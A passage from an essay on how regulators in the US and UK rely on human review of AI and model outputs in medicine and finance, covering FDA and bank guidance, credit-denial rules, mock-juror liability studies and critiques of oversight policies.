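The FDA issued its current, nonbinding guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by identifying its inputs, describing its method and testing in plain language, and pointing out missing or unexpected data. Clinicians should also be able to see how the software applied its logic to the particular patient.

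That last recommendation matters most for the 80-year-old woman on enoxaparin. A screen that only listed her details would correctly show no missing inputs, even though the model had left her sex out of the calculation.

A language model that calculates the number itself can't reliably meet this recommendation, because its explanation of how it got the number may be wrong. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists the failure to address AI as one of the guidance's gaps.

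The FDA takes automation bias into account by treating software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. An anaesthetic dose during an operation probably counts, but a dose of blood thinner due in a few hours might not. Lack of time is also only one reason people miss errors. For example, the Greek teachers who deferred to a wrong mark had the answer key in front of them.

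Under the guidance, developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but they don't have to plant errors and count how many of them clinicians find. The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so a product could meet it even if most clinicians never opened the explanation.

Software that meets all four conditions can go on sale without an FDA review of its accuracy, which leaves the clinician's review as one of the main safeguards. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A reviewer who sees one recommendation has nothing to compare it with unless the software shows the reasons for it.

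### American banks, brokers and lenders

US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains that the new guidance covers how banks develop, test and monitor models that turn data into estimates. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic, so a loan schedule that a language model builds in Excel could fall outside it for both reasons.

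The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out many AI questions themselves. In April the supervisors were planning to ask for information about how banks use AI. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so the exclusion doesn't permit them to act on unchecked figures.

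FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told them in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm must have a reasonable system for supervising its business, and it is responsible for what it tells customers, whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it. If a broker sends a client an AI-drafted report that gives a fund's return as 8.4% instead of 4.8%, the firm is responsible for the error. These rules rely on supervisors being able to recognise misleading figures, but each firm decides how to check for them.

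Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons, which makes the applicant another possible reviewer. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, so a plausible explanation that a model writes afterwards is not enough.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose repayments exceed 43% of their income, and a model reports 43.5% for someone whose true figure is 42.5%. The refusal letter might give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", and it need not include the 43.5%. An applicant who knows the limit could recalculate the ratio and complain, but most people would have no reason to doubt the stated reason. The duty to give reasons also helps less with biased loan prices. A borrower who gets a loan at 6.6% instead of 6.5% was not refused, so they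 usually get no such list of reasons.

### The United Kingdom

The UK relies mainly on existing regulators and general laws. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people can contest a significant automated decision about them and ask for a person to intervene if the decision was made without "meaningful human involvement". An employee who approves every refusal without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement, but the act doesn't define "meaningful" by how many errors the employee finds.

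The Bank of England's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Unlike the new American guidance, the principles do not exclude generative AI. British financial firms must also name senior managers who are personally accountable for particular parts of the business, which makes it clearer whom to question when a figure is wrong.

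### The legal risk of overruling a model

A reviewer's right to overrule a model is worth less if overruling it makes a lawsuit harder to defend. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on experiments with mock jurors. The main one was published in *NEJM AI* in mid-2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 adults invented cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

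The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate. Jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
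| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that half of its alerts are false | 48.8% |

The 48.8% figure comes from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. In the lung cancer case, which followed the same pattern, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it.

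A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan therefore has a legal reason to act on the AI's alert. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of those patients have a bleed. Following up all 100 would find the five but give the other 95 an unnecessary test.

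Whenever the AI and the radiologist disagreed, the AI was right, so the experiment can't show how jurors treat a doctor who accepts a wrong output, which is the usual danger with a silent numerical error. An experiment about a chemotherapy dose comes closer to testing this. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer first ran it with 2,000 US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

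In each version, an AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German physicians |
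|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, but the differences it reports between the groups imply 6.07.

Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. US adults scored a doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Agreeing with the AI made either decision look more reasonable, even though the patient had the same treatment and came to harm whether or not the AI had recommended it.

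Participants rated the doctor about the same for rejecting an unusual dose (5.03) as for accepting it (5.16), and the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Participants had no indication that the unusual dose was a mistake, so they might judge an obvious error differently. Correcting a wrong dose also often prevents the injury and therefore the lawsuit, but the experiment leaves out this benefit because the patient is always harmed.

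The responses date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants because they failed attention checks or did not finish. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Even so, both lines of research suggest that reviewers should record why they overrule a model. The pharmacist who cuts the 80-year-old woman's enoxaparin to once a day is rejecting what looks like the standard dose, and recording the patient's correct clearance of 28 would explain the decision.

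Some practices that could help catch errors also seem to protect doctors in court. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which nearly 75% found against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first is similar to having a pharmacist calculate a dose before seeing the model's figure. The radiologist missed a bleed in both scenarios, so the experiment tested how careful the radiologist seemed to jurors, not whether reading twice catches more errors.

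### Whether oversight rules protect people or shift the blame

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can do harm. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, yet the promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame for failures from those who built or bought the system to the reviewer.

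Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to several rules for health and finance. The Commission exempts some systems on the condition that a case handler reviews their output, and American software can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician can check it. In both cases, human review helps justify lighter regulation of the model, although nobody has measured how often these reviewers catch errors.

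Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as in control.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that somebody has to answer for a decision. A patient can question a doctor, ask for a correction and complain to a licensing board, and a court can hold the doctor to account. Software can't lose a licence. The American Medical Association takes a similar position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which rules out licensing AI as a physician. A named person can also consider facts the model never had, such as a borrower's new job.

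This reply is convincing about what should happen after someone discovers an error. If the woman on enoxaparin starts to bleed, her family needs someone who can stop the drug and find out why the dose was wrong, even if that person missed the mistake beforehand. The reply is weaker as a defence of relying on review to prevent errors. Holding a pharmacist responsible doesn't make a clearance of 33 look more suspicious, and it is unfair if the hospital allows only ten seconds per prescription.

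Green's alternative keeps people involved, but a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach for the AI Act. For a dosing model, the evidence could include the share of planted errors that a hospital's own pharmacists caught. Public approval may suit a benefits agency better than a private bank choosing bookkeeping software, but the bank could still test its staff with planted errors before relying on them to catch real ones.

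Doctors want to move some of the liability as well. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure could help doctors in court, since jurors who knew an AI's error rate were more lenient. But a doctor who can never be liable for an AI's mistake has one less reason to look for it. A law could keep some of that incentive by protecting only clinicians who had made a reasonable check, such as recalculating a dose close to a cut-off.
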